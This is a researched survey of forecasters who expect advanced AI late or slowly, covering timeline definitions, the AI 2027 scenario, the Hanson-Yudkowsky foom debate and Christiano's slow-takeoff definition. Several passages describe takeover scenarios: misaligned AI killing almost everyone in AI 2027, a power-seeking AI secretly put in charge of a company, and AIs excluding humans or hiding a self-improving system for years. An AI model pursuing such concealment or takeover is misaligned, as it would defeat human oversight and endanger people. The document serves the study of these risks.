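# Long-timeline dissenters within the AI-risk-concerned community

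## Who the dissenters are and what they disagree about

By 2025, people who worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe commonly expected human-level AI before about 2030. A minority, who took part in the same debates and forums and sometimes worked in the same organisations, expected it to arrive later or to change the world more slowly once it did. These dissenters include economists, forecasters and AI safety researchers. They never formed a single school of thought, and they disagree with one another about how dangerous AI is as well as when it will arrive.

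### Terms

A timeline, in this debate, is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, usually given as a probability distribution over future years. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The milestone is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, but definitions vary and the dates vary with them. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander sets the threshold at 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra suspects that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a less capable system in mind than others do.

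Some forecasters therefore use a milestone based on jobs. Full automation of remote work is the point at which AI can do essentially every job that a person can do from a computer. This excludes jobs such as plumbing and surgery. The milestone depends only on what AI is able to do, so AI could reach it even if employers kept paying people to do remote jobs.

When AGI arrives and how fast it then changes things are separate questions. Alexander's median for AGI is 2034, and he gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. Takeoff speed is how fast AI's capability or its effects grow once AI is near human level. Cotra measures it by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring if in 2028 AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists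 and engineers who improve batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. On a fast-takeoff view, AI would produce technology that people would have taken centuries to reach in only months or days, while on a slow-takeoff view the world would become unrecognisable over some years. Cotra suspects that many people who doubt that AI threatens human survival expect research to speed up only modestly, even when they expect AGI very soon.

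### The short-timeline view in 2025

The best-known statement of the short-timeline view is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Eli Lifland and three others in April 2025. It follows a fictional company that trains its AI mainly to help with AI research. By early 2026 the company's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. In early 2027 its systems come close to automating all coding, and from there each better system speeds up the research that leads to the next. About a year after coding is automated, the company has superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task. In one of the story's two endings, the race with China continues and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and changes its methods, and its AI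 turns out to be safe.

The year in the title misled many readers. In a November 2025 note, the authors explained that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland said in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the scenario's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that his median had already moved later by the time of publication.

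Short timelines were common in the field. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. That April, the forecaster Ege Erdil (2025) complained in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that people in the field often treated timelines of one to ten years as a "default position" that others had to argue against.

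In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) splits the wider outlook into three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. A person can reject one claim and keep the rest. Someone who rejects the first will probably expect superintelligence to come late, while someone who rejects only the third may accept an early date and still expect decades of ordinary adjustment.

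### One question, three answers

In 2023 Oliver Habryka, who helps run the web forum LessWrong, held a three-hour written conversation with three forecasters, which they published as *AI Timelines*. The forecasters were Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI; Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy; and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Habryka asked when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

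Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same kind of model, which estimates how much compute (computing power, counted in operations) it would take to train AGI, lowers that estimate as algorithms improve, and projects when someone will have enough. They disagreed about the inputs. Cotra thought language models were still poor at learning new skills from a few examples and erratic on unfamiliar material. She expected developers to overcome both faults with bigger models and a good deal of tinkering. Useful products had also arrived about two years later than she had pictured. Kokotajlo conceded the delays but thought they would amount to only a few years, because an AI company can use a rough tool for its own research long before it has a product ready to sell.

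They also disagreed about how much time to allow for unforeseen problems. Kokotajlo thought the other two were multiplying the time in their forecasts, whereas he would add about three years. He argued that projects overrun when people plan them by imagining a series of steps, but that nobody halves the slope of a well-established trend to allow for such overruns. His own date, though, came partly from imagining steps. He could easily see AGI happening in 2025, and had doubled the wait to reach 2027.

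Erdil instead split his forecast into two cases. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would judge the compute model to have captured all or most of what mattered. If he had trusted the model fully, his dates would have been close to Cotra's. In the other case, he saw no clear path to AGI and assumed the kind of long wait appropriate for a technology that is possible but that nobody has a concrete plan to build. Combining the two cases gives a late median with a very long tail.

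He also expected that in ten years a single AI company might earn about $30 billion a year, and that in five years AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. He thought the systems would be valuable but still have bizarre gaps. His example was GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which users reported could not play tic-tac-toe. He expected the AI industry to look much like today's technology industry.

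Near the end, Kokotajlo sketched a fast scenario as a thought experiment rather than a forecast, and all three said how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 if events reached each stage of it.

| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (2023) | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A model better than GPT-4 works as a general assistant (late 2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
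| Millions treat AI as a coworker; AI researchers are about twice as productive (late 2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| AI does basically all the research at one company (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil's estimate leaps in the last row because he took the AI to be running the company by itself, which he could hardly imagine happening without AGI. He said that if it could automate only the company's research, he might raise his estimate slightly or not at all. Cotra thought such a lopsided system quite likely. She compared it to a grizzly bear catching salmon, superb at what it evolved to do and slow to learn anything else. The two sides have disagreed ever since about whether AI can automate AI research well before it can automate most other office work.

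### What a median leaves out

A median gives only the halfway point of a distribution. Erdil's median was 40 years, but he also gave a one-in-three chance of more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of more than 175. Kokotajlo's median of 4 years meant he saw a 50% chance of such AI by the end of 2027. Cotra's median was nine years later than Kokotajlo's, yet she gave about a 25% chance to full replacement of remote jobs within three or four years. She remarked that the difference between her 25% and his 50% was roughly one bit of evidence, which is easy to come by and hard to argue about.

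In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord stresses how much uncertainty a timeline forecast can contain. Kokotajlo was then forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thought 2028 was the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divided the forecast by American presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. An official who heard only the median, "four years", would badly misunderstand the forecast.

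Ord concludes that the two camps often emphasize different parts of the same probability distribution. One side stresses that AI might transform the world within a few years, the other that a later date is more likely, and both can be right. This explains only some of the disagreement. In 2023, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 and Erdil gave 6%, so their distributions differ no matter which part each emphasizes.

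### Three kinds of dissenter

One group, economists and economics-minded forecasters, looks at growth rates, revenues, investment and the inputs that run short when others become plentiful. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about these questions for well over a decade, and expects progress to be gradual and spread across many organisations. He also thinks the risk gets too much attention. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into the problem, because people will understand it better later, resources spent on it now could be used elsewhere, and concrete signs of trouble should appear before it is too late.

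Erdil belongs to the same group but has a different attitude to the danger. In 2023, Kokotajlo asked him what would happen if an AI company in 2030 deliberately built a power-seeking AI and secretly put it in charge. Erdil replied that nothing notable would happen, because the systems of 2030 would not be capable enough to manage the company. His answer was only about 2030 and does not imply that the same act would be safe in 2060. In later writing, he departs further from the usual takeover story, in which AI advances rapidly inside a data centre while the outside world changes little. He thinks that AI must first automate much of the economy, and that explosive growth could follow.

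A second group thinks that current models lack particular abilities that real work requires. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), reported that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small language-model tools for jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips, and that the experience had lengthened his timelines. He argued that companies were slow to adopt the models mainly because it is hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of them, rather than because managers were timid. His median at the time was 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does in any white-collar work. People in this group accept that the missing abilities will come, and their dates depend on how long they think that will take.

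The new-paradigm view is more radical. Its holders think that language models will never become AGI and that a different kind of algorithm will. Its main representative here is Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies the brain's algorithms as part of his work on AI safety. He is also the most alarmed of the dissenters. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes an old scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little compute. Without a future technical breakthrough, that system would be severely misaligned, meaning that its goals would clash with what people want. Most safety researchers have dropped this scenario, but Byrnes still believes something close to it.

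The last two groups are not clearly separate. In the 2025 dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one participant argued that children mostly work out a concept such as "chair" for themselves and attach the word afterwards, whereas language models copy their concepts from people. One could read this difference as a missing ability or as a sign that the whole method is wrong.

A person's timeline is a poor guide to how worried they are about AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, decline to name a year for its arrival. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, they write that it may take another ten years or a breakthrough may come tomorrow.

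Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who are just outside the community, expect the economic and social effects of AI to unfold over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* presents their essay *AI as Normal Technology* as the natural opposite of *AI 2027*. Their arguments about the slow spread of technology overlap with those of the economists, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not share the community's starting worry about superintelligence.

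### What "long" has come to mean

These labels are relative, and their meanings have changed. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the change in April 2025 in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with short timelines argued that very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, and that preparation should start at once because it could take just as long. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years, and thought the effort would be better spent on bias, surveillance and working conditions. As late as 2016, one author wrote 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By 2025, many people who disputed short timelines were themselves predicting advanced AI in the 2030s, a prospect that Toner called jarring in its own right.

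The average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus shifted the same way. Forethought reports that the expected wait for AGI there fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. In April 2025, Erdil's median forecast put full automation of remote work about 20 years away, which would have placed him at the edge of the short-timeline camp before ChatGPT. He noted that most people in the world would still find that forecast quite aggressive, and that the economist William Nordhaus thought the wait might exceed a century.

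The dissenters have changed their timelines too, so any view of theirs needs a date. In *Updating my AI timelines* (2022), Matthew Barnett wrote that he had become known as "a long AI timelines guy" after offering bets against short timelines earlier that year, and that he had since shifted substantially towards shorter ones. Between 2023 and 2026, Erdil's distribution moved earlier, while Kokotajlo's moved somewhat later.

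The old meaning of "long" may survive outside technology circles. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Toner's essay, one member recalled a recent gathering of computational physicists where someone asked whether an AI could soon replace them at work. People laughed, and the answer was "not in our lifetimes".

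## Robin Hanson's case for gradual and distant AI

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky expected an AI to become able to improve its own design, use each improvement to find the next, and within weeks or even hours become far more capable than anything else on Earth. Hanson thought this scenario, nicknamed "foom", was very unlikely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's employer, published the posts in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The two men also debated the question in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, which planned a new panel on it for October 2026, according to Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026).

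By Hanson's account, he and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century, and both wanted some people to work on making it safe. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded system would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

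Hanson's long timeline originally applied only to AI that people program themselves. He expected machine intelligence to come first from brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. Based on trends, he thought that was two to six decades away. He expected programmed AI to take longer because most of the older AI researchers he knew thought success was many decades off.

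### Many small innovations

Hanson began with an imaginary business plan. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It will improve them repeatedly, keeping the results to itself, until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They understood the power of computers earlier than almost anyone and used their own tools to make new ones, but they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped them much, because a useful tool also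 depends on thousands of small insights that accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

Hanson made the point with an analogy to cities in a 2010 post in the same collection. The land around New York was worth trillions of dollars, mostly because of how the city is organised, and no one fully understands why it works. Yet nobody fears that a theorist will discover the deep mathematics of cities, build a perfect one and dominate the world. Cities work because people have got many interdependent details right, and Hanson thought minds were similar. He also considered what would happen if an AI project found twenty deep insights in a row, each of which doubled its system's effectiveness. The total gain would be a factor of about a million, which he thought would still be nowhere near enough for foom, and he saw no sign in AI research of insights arriving at such a rate.

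Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI. Engelbart's tools helped his team but left their brains unchanged, whereas an AI that rewrites its own algorithms changes the thing that does the improving. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows linearly (y = mt), reaching $30 after three years. If the owner reinvests it, the total grows in proportion to its own size (dy/dt = my), which gives exponential growth. He did not think equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI, but he used them to explain why he expected past trends to break.

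He cited natural selection, which works without any insight, as evidence that improvements need not become steadily harder to find. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and a human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size.

Hanson replied that anyone who picks two things that speed each other up, and leaves out everything else, can build a model that predicts explosive growth. In real economies dozens of factors change together, with several such loops and diminishing returns, and the usual result is steady exponential growth with rare jumps. He also tested Yudkowsky's reading of history, arguing that if changes to the process of discovery matter most, writing and science should have caused the great accelerations. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people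 could write and what they wrote did little for crops. Scientific thinking appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky said that Hanson had read too much into his account, and Hanson asked why, in that case, anyone should expect the next such change to cause a speedup.

Both men were arguing from cases in which no AI was making the improvements. Engelbart's failure shows that a head start in tools is not enough for a team of people. The evolutionary record suggests that better brain designs were not running out at the human level, but natural selection found those designs, and an AI might be better or worse at finding them.

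### Content and architecture

Hanson next distinguished an AI system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small pieces that can be added separately. If capability depends mostly on architecture, one brilliant team could leap ahead. If it depends mostly on content, every team has to accumulate that content, and progress will probably be slower and more widely shared.

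Hanson took the idea partly from Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat built Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever made. Lenat concluded from it that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, and began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable, and thought anyone who admired Eurisko should take its inventor's conclusion seriously.

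Yudkowsky answered that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in an AI system with a random label and seeing what the system could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play just as well, while Cyc would keep only a little logic and perhaps the ability to count. He argued that a chimpanzee's brain is vastly more sophisticated than Cyc, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. He saw intelligence as the ability to learn, which he thought came mostly from architecture. Hanson objected that random labels would also ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation. He added that babies inherit expectations about which patterns matter, and that adults spend years directing babies' attention and telling them things.

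Language models have since confirmed part of what each man predicted. They learn from a huge body of human writing, and Hanson had said that AI would need to inherit large parts of what people had already created. But they learn through a general method, without anyone entering facts by hand. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. Human writing is hardly raw data, but the method is much closer to the one he dismissed than to Cyc.

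### Copying and trade

Hanson objected mainly to the idea that foom would happen in one project that leaves everyone else behind, while most other critics objected to its speed. In his account, the best competitor gets further ahead of the rest when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when winning once makes it easier to win again. The gap narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they need supplies from one another. Early humans displaced their rivals, but the gains from farming and industry were less concentrated, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

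He then pictured an AI industry in which developers serve customers, follow common standards, share content and compete for market share. If each system improves mostly by adding content, at a rate that depends on how much content already exists, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any one firm getting far ahead. He also expected ordinary institutions to limit the danger. He argued that owners of pit bulls should have to show that they can pay for any harm their dogs do, and that AI developers could similarly carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to test for harmful behaviour and slow development.

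Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems could share what they knew. Two systems with different designs might each see an apple and form a concept of it, but their thoughts would be "written in a different language". He noted that AI programmers almost never bought ready-made knowledge for a new system, because it was easier to have the system learn everything again. He also objected that even if no AI outran the other AIs, all of them together might outrun humanity, and they would then gain by excluding humans from the system. Hanson answered that AIs would rely on property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions by exterminating people.

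Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if the foom took two years instead of one week. Hanson observed that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

Readers still dispute who was right about sharing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later LessWrong post that scores the debate, favours Hanson because people have combined AI models by averaging their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. One commenter objected that this seems to work only for diffusion models, which generate images. Another would have given the point to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything. Hanson's argument doesn't depend on sharing weights, though, because a rival that learns how a new system works can train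 its own. Such a leak would narrow the gap even if no model could directly use what another had learned.

### Growth modes

Hanson's confidence that no project would run away with the world came partly from a model of economic history that he had built a decade earlier. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took estimates of world output over some two million years and fitted them with a few exponential curves, one for each way of life. In the simplest version, total output is a sum:

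Y(t) = a₁·2^(t/d₁) + a₂·2^(t/d₂) + a₃·2^(t/d₃)

Each *d* is a mode's doubling time, and each *a* is its size at the starting date. A new mode with a short doubling time can be too small to notice for a long time, because the old mode makes up nearly all of the total. Once the new mode catches up, the whole economy quickly shifts to the new growth rate. Hanson also fitted a version in which the modes can partly replace or support one another instead of adding up.

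The economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years while people lived by foraging, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The farming economy therefore grew nearly 300 times as fast as the foraging economy, and the industrial economy about 60 times as fast as the farming one. If the next transition speeds up growth by a similar factor, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a wider range of one month to four years, and thought the transition might come within about 50 years. By the time of the debate he was guessing at a week to a month, and doubling every month would make the economy about 4,000 times larger after a year.

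Hanson's position is gradual only in a limited sense. In December 2008 he advised people to watch for a transition sometime in the next century, lasting several years, to world growth two or three orders of magnitude faster. He denied that this growth would start inside one machine. Someone who read only his objections to foom could easily think he expected a century without major change.

Yudkowsky thought Hanson's model was circular, because putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category already implies that AI will behave like the others. He pointed out that Hanson would predict a doubling time of about a month whether the next great invention was superintelligence or a set of pills that each added five IQ points. He thought this was far too slow for superintelligence and far too fast for the pills. Hanson claimed only moderate confidence in the series,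 and gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as before.

The data are also thin, since three modes give only two transitions from which to predict a third. The figures for early output rest on estimates of prehistoric population, so the foraging curve is mostly guesswork. *A note on historical economic growth*, on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, points out that the same history could reflect continuous acceleration instead of separate modes, which would remove the reason for expecting a jump of a particular size. The model does show that much faster growth would have precedents, but it gives little basis for predicting which technology would cause it or when AI would reach human level.

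### Dividing by five per cent

Hanson later argued for a distant date on different grounds. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he went back to a conference in his old field, the use of probability in AI. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges found 26.7% of its sentences true, and 7.9% relevant and important enough to describe a main event. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that in twenty years his field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability, without noticeably speeding up. Other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

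He kept putting the question to experienced researchers he met, and added their answers until 2017. He asked them to judge their field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because otherwise they might choose a definition that happened to favour whatever had since gone well.

If a field has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same speed, it needs another 20(1 − f)/f years. The last column of the table shows the result for some of the answers.

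| Field | Researcher, year | Share covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | not given | 80 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | faster in last five years | 180 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | steady | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | steady | 380 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | faster in last five years | 380 |
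| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | already past human level | further ahead | 0 |

Hanson concluded that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps a great many centuries. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculated a median of 372 years from 2020, which is exactly what an answer of 5% given in 2012 implies.

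The calculation is very sensitive to the assumption of constant speed. A field that had covered 5% would need a little under 70 more years, instead of 380, if its pace doubled every twenty years. Of the nine people in Hanson's sample whose view of the pace is recorded, four saw progress speeding up, three saw it as steady and two saw it slowing. Most of those who reported a speedup answered in 2014 or later, when neural networks were transforming the field.

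Hanson's own model of history also conflicts with the assumption that research will continue at a constant pace for centuries. If emulated minds arrive within a few decades and multiply the rate of growth by a hundred, and research speeds up equally, 380 years of progress at the old pace would take less than four. His two forecasts are compatible only if the long one describes research done by people at the present rate. The survey alone therefore does not give a calendar date for human-level AI, whichever route produces it. AI systems already do enough research to make a constant pace harder to assume. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Patel estimated that one person would need about 4,000 years of full-time work to do as much thinking.

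The sample was small and informal: about fifteen people whom Hanson happened to meet. AI Impacts had put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in 2016, and the 107 usable answers implied a median of only 36 years from 2020. Two thirds of respondents said that progress was accelerating. Hanson suggested that the difference might come from experience, since he had asked only people with at least twenty years in a field, and AI Impacts checked:

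| Time in the field | Respondents | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Experience explains a good part of the gap, though eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Veterans may know better how many obstacles remain. But the same pattern would appear if most of the progress had been recent, because a researcher who joined in 2010 would be averaging only the years of fast progress. The larger survey also left out fields beyond machine learning, including analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, where Hanson's respondents had seen slow progress.

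The percentages also lack a clear meaning, because nobody has a unit for distance to human-level ability, and the last part could be much easier or harder than the first. In the 2016 survey, people who answered for machine learning as a whole implied a median of 32 years, while those who answered for a narrow field such as robotics implied 44. If machine learning as a whole includes those fields, it should not reach human level before they do. The extrapolation also assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median field reaches human level, as if each field had to solve its problems separately. Years of slow progress in each field could be a poor guide to future progress if a general method worked in many of them at once.

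### The 2019 interview

When AI Impacts asked Hanson about his 2012 estimate in the 2019 interview, he still thought AI was probably at least a century away. The interviewers objected that many researchers, asked directly, say 40 or 50 years. Hanson replied that people give confident, simple answers about abstract, distant things, and remember the difficulties only when they think about something close to them. He said that researchers in one survey had put the loss of most jobs about twice as far off as when computers could do almost everything. He therefore trusted a researcher's judgement of twenty years' work on a familiar problem more than the same person's guess about AI in general.

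The 2016 survey gives this defence only weak support. When respondents directly estimated when there would be an even chance of human-level machine intelligence, their median answer was 36 years from 2020, the same figure that the progress question implied. Other wordings of the direct question gave less consistent results. Asking people about a familiar field does not seem to make them more pessimistic by itself, and much of the difference between 36 years and several centuries comes from who answered.

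In the interview, Hanson also applied his 2008 argument about small innovations to the question of when AI will arrive. Suppose the average expected wait is 200 years. If AI depends on one great discovery that could come at any time, there is about a 0.5% chance of it next year, which he agreed would be high enough to justify preparing now. If AI needs thousands of modest advances, the arrival date should fall much closer to the average, and an early surprise is much less likely. Evidence from other fields favoured modest advances. Citations to research papers are distributed in much the same way in every field, and the few most famous papers receive a fairly small share of the total. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten leading players at the board game Go, was a real jump,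 but he thought it was no bigger than others in seventy years of computing, and earlier AI booms had also produced astonishing demonstrations.

Hanson applied the same reasoning to the human brain. Chimpanzee and human brains look much alike in fine detail, and he accepted the common view that humans surpassed chimpanzees because modest improvements in watching, imitating and speaking let them accumulate culture. Evidence of an important difference in architecture would change his mind, as would examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system.

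The argument about small steps narrows the range of likely dates around an average, but it doesn't supply the average. Hanson took that from the survey, so any error there would carry over in full. Many small advances can also follow one another quickly. He gave his estimate of a century or more in 2012 and 2019, before ChatGPT and before it was clear how far the acceleration that some of his later respondents had begun to report would go.

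## Why slow takeoff and long timelines are different claims

Hanson expected human-level AI to be far off and to arrive gradually. Paul Christiano, the best-known gradualist after him, also seemed to hold both views. Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training language models on human ratings, and now heads the Alignment Research Center. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, says the "gradualist torch" passed from Hanson to him. One reader later recalled that people had conflated "slow timelines and smooth takeoff" because Christiano seemed to believe in both. The two claims are separate, as a precise definition of slow takeoff from 2018 shows.

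### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

At a steady rate, an economy must grow about 9% a year to double in eight years, 19% to double in four, 41% to double in two, and 100% to double in one. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, and even the "slow" case involves faster growth than the world as a whole has had in the lifetime of anyone now living.

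Two invented economies show how the definition works. Both start with an output of 100, and both double in year 8.

| Year | Growth, slow takeoff | Output | Growth, fast takeoff | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 15% | 133 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 20% | 159 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 25% | 199 | 3% | 116 |
| 6 | 35% | 269 | 3% | 119 |
| 7 | 60% | 430 | 3% | 123 |
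| 8 | 100% | 861 | 100% | 246 |

In the slow case, output more than doubles between the start of year 3 and the end of year 6, a year before year 8 begins. In the fast case, output grows by no more than 13% in any four-year period before year 8.

AI Impacts extended the test to growth at any speed, asking whether every doubling in *n* years had followed a completed doubling in 4*n* years or less. Hanson's simplest model of the next growth mode would fail this test if taken literally. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows by only a fifth in four years, and a new mode that doubles every month is still about 4,000 times smaller than the old one a year before it catches up. Hanson's gradualism concerned how widely AI developers would share in progress, not how suddenly output would accelerate.

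The definition doesn't fix the date of year 1, which could be 2027 or 2090. Kokotajlo expects AGI soon and a fast takeoff. Byrnes thinks AGI won't arrive until someone finds a new kind of algorithm, but he expects an abrupt takeoff after that. The date still has some bearing on the speed. If superintelligence is only a few years away and economic output starts doubling every year soon afterwards, weaker AI has very little time to spread and double output first.

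### Why a slow takeoff can bring large effects sooner

At the end of year 7, the slow-takeoff economy in the table is three and a half times as large as the fast-takeoff economy. If both worlds reach their first one-year doubling at the same time, the slow-takeoff world has already been through years of upheaval by then, while AI has hardly affected the growth figures in the fast-takeoff world.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the full version, so someone will build it earlier. An AI slightly less capable than an extremely intelligent one would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. The stronger system would therefore enter a world that weaker systems had already changed.

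Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that it was misleading to describe this as AI having a larger impact sooner. People who believe in slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so they may expect large effects at a later date than he did. The effects come early only relative to when superintelligence becomes possible, and the two sides disagree about when that is. He is right that the comparison depends on what one holds fixed. In the table, both economies reach year 8 together. If the slow one instead started ten years after the other, its people would see big changes later, though they would still have more warning before the final acceleration.

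They also disagreed about how useful an almost-general AI would be. In the discussion that followed, readers compared such a system to a steam engine without pistons, which supplies no power however close it is to completion. The reply on Christiano's behalf was that people had built and used worse engines before good ones. Either point can hold, depending on the technology. How the definition applies depends on whether the missing parts of an AI system reduce its economic value a little or nearly to zero, and on how long developers take to supply them.

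### The 2021 exchange and the Olympiad odds

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in autumn 2021, mostly in online chat. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. He asked whether Yudkowsky could picture a graph of the strength of chess programs over time, and whether the arrival of neural networks would be a noticeable jump on it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had difficulty finding a bet that would separate their views. Yudkowsky named several events he thought more likely in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own, including the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the world ended and someone spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model. In the comments on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 with real growth above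 10%, caused by automation. Four years of 10% growth compounds to only 46%, so this was a much weaker condition than the doubling in his definition of slow takeoff. It was still hard to turn into a bet because, as Christiano noted, Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the end of the world was already close.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six hard problems. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of winning gold by the end of 2025.

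They agreed that an AI winning gold would give Yudkowsky one bit of credit, doubling his weight relative to Christiano's in a simple scoring scheme, because he had assigned that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If no AI won gold, Christiano's advantage would be only a factor of 92/84, or about an eighth of a bit. Commenters objected that even a doubling was too much, since neither man had thought about the contest for more than a few hours, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

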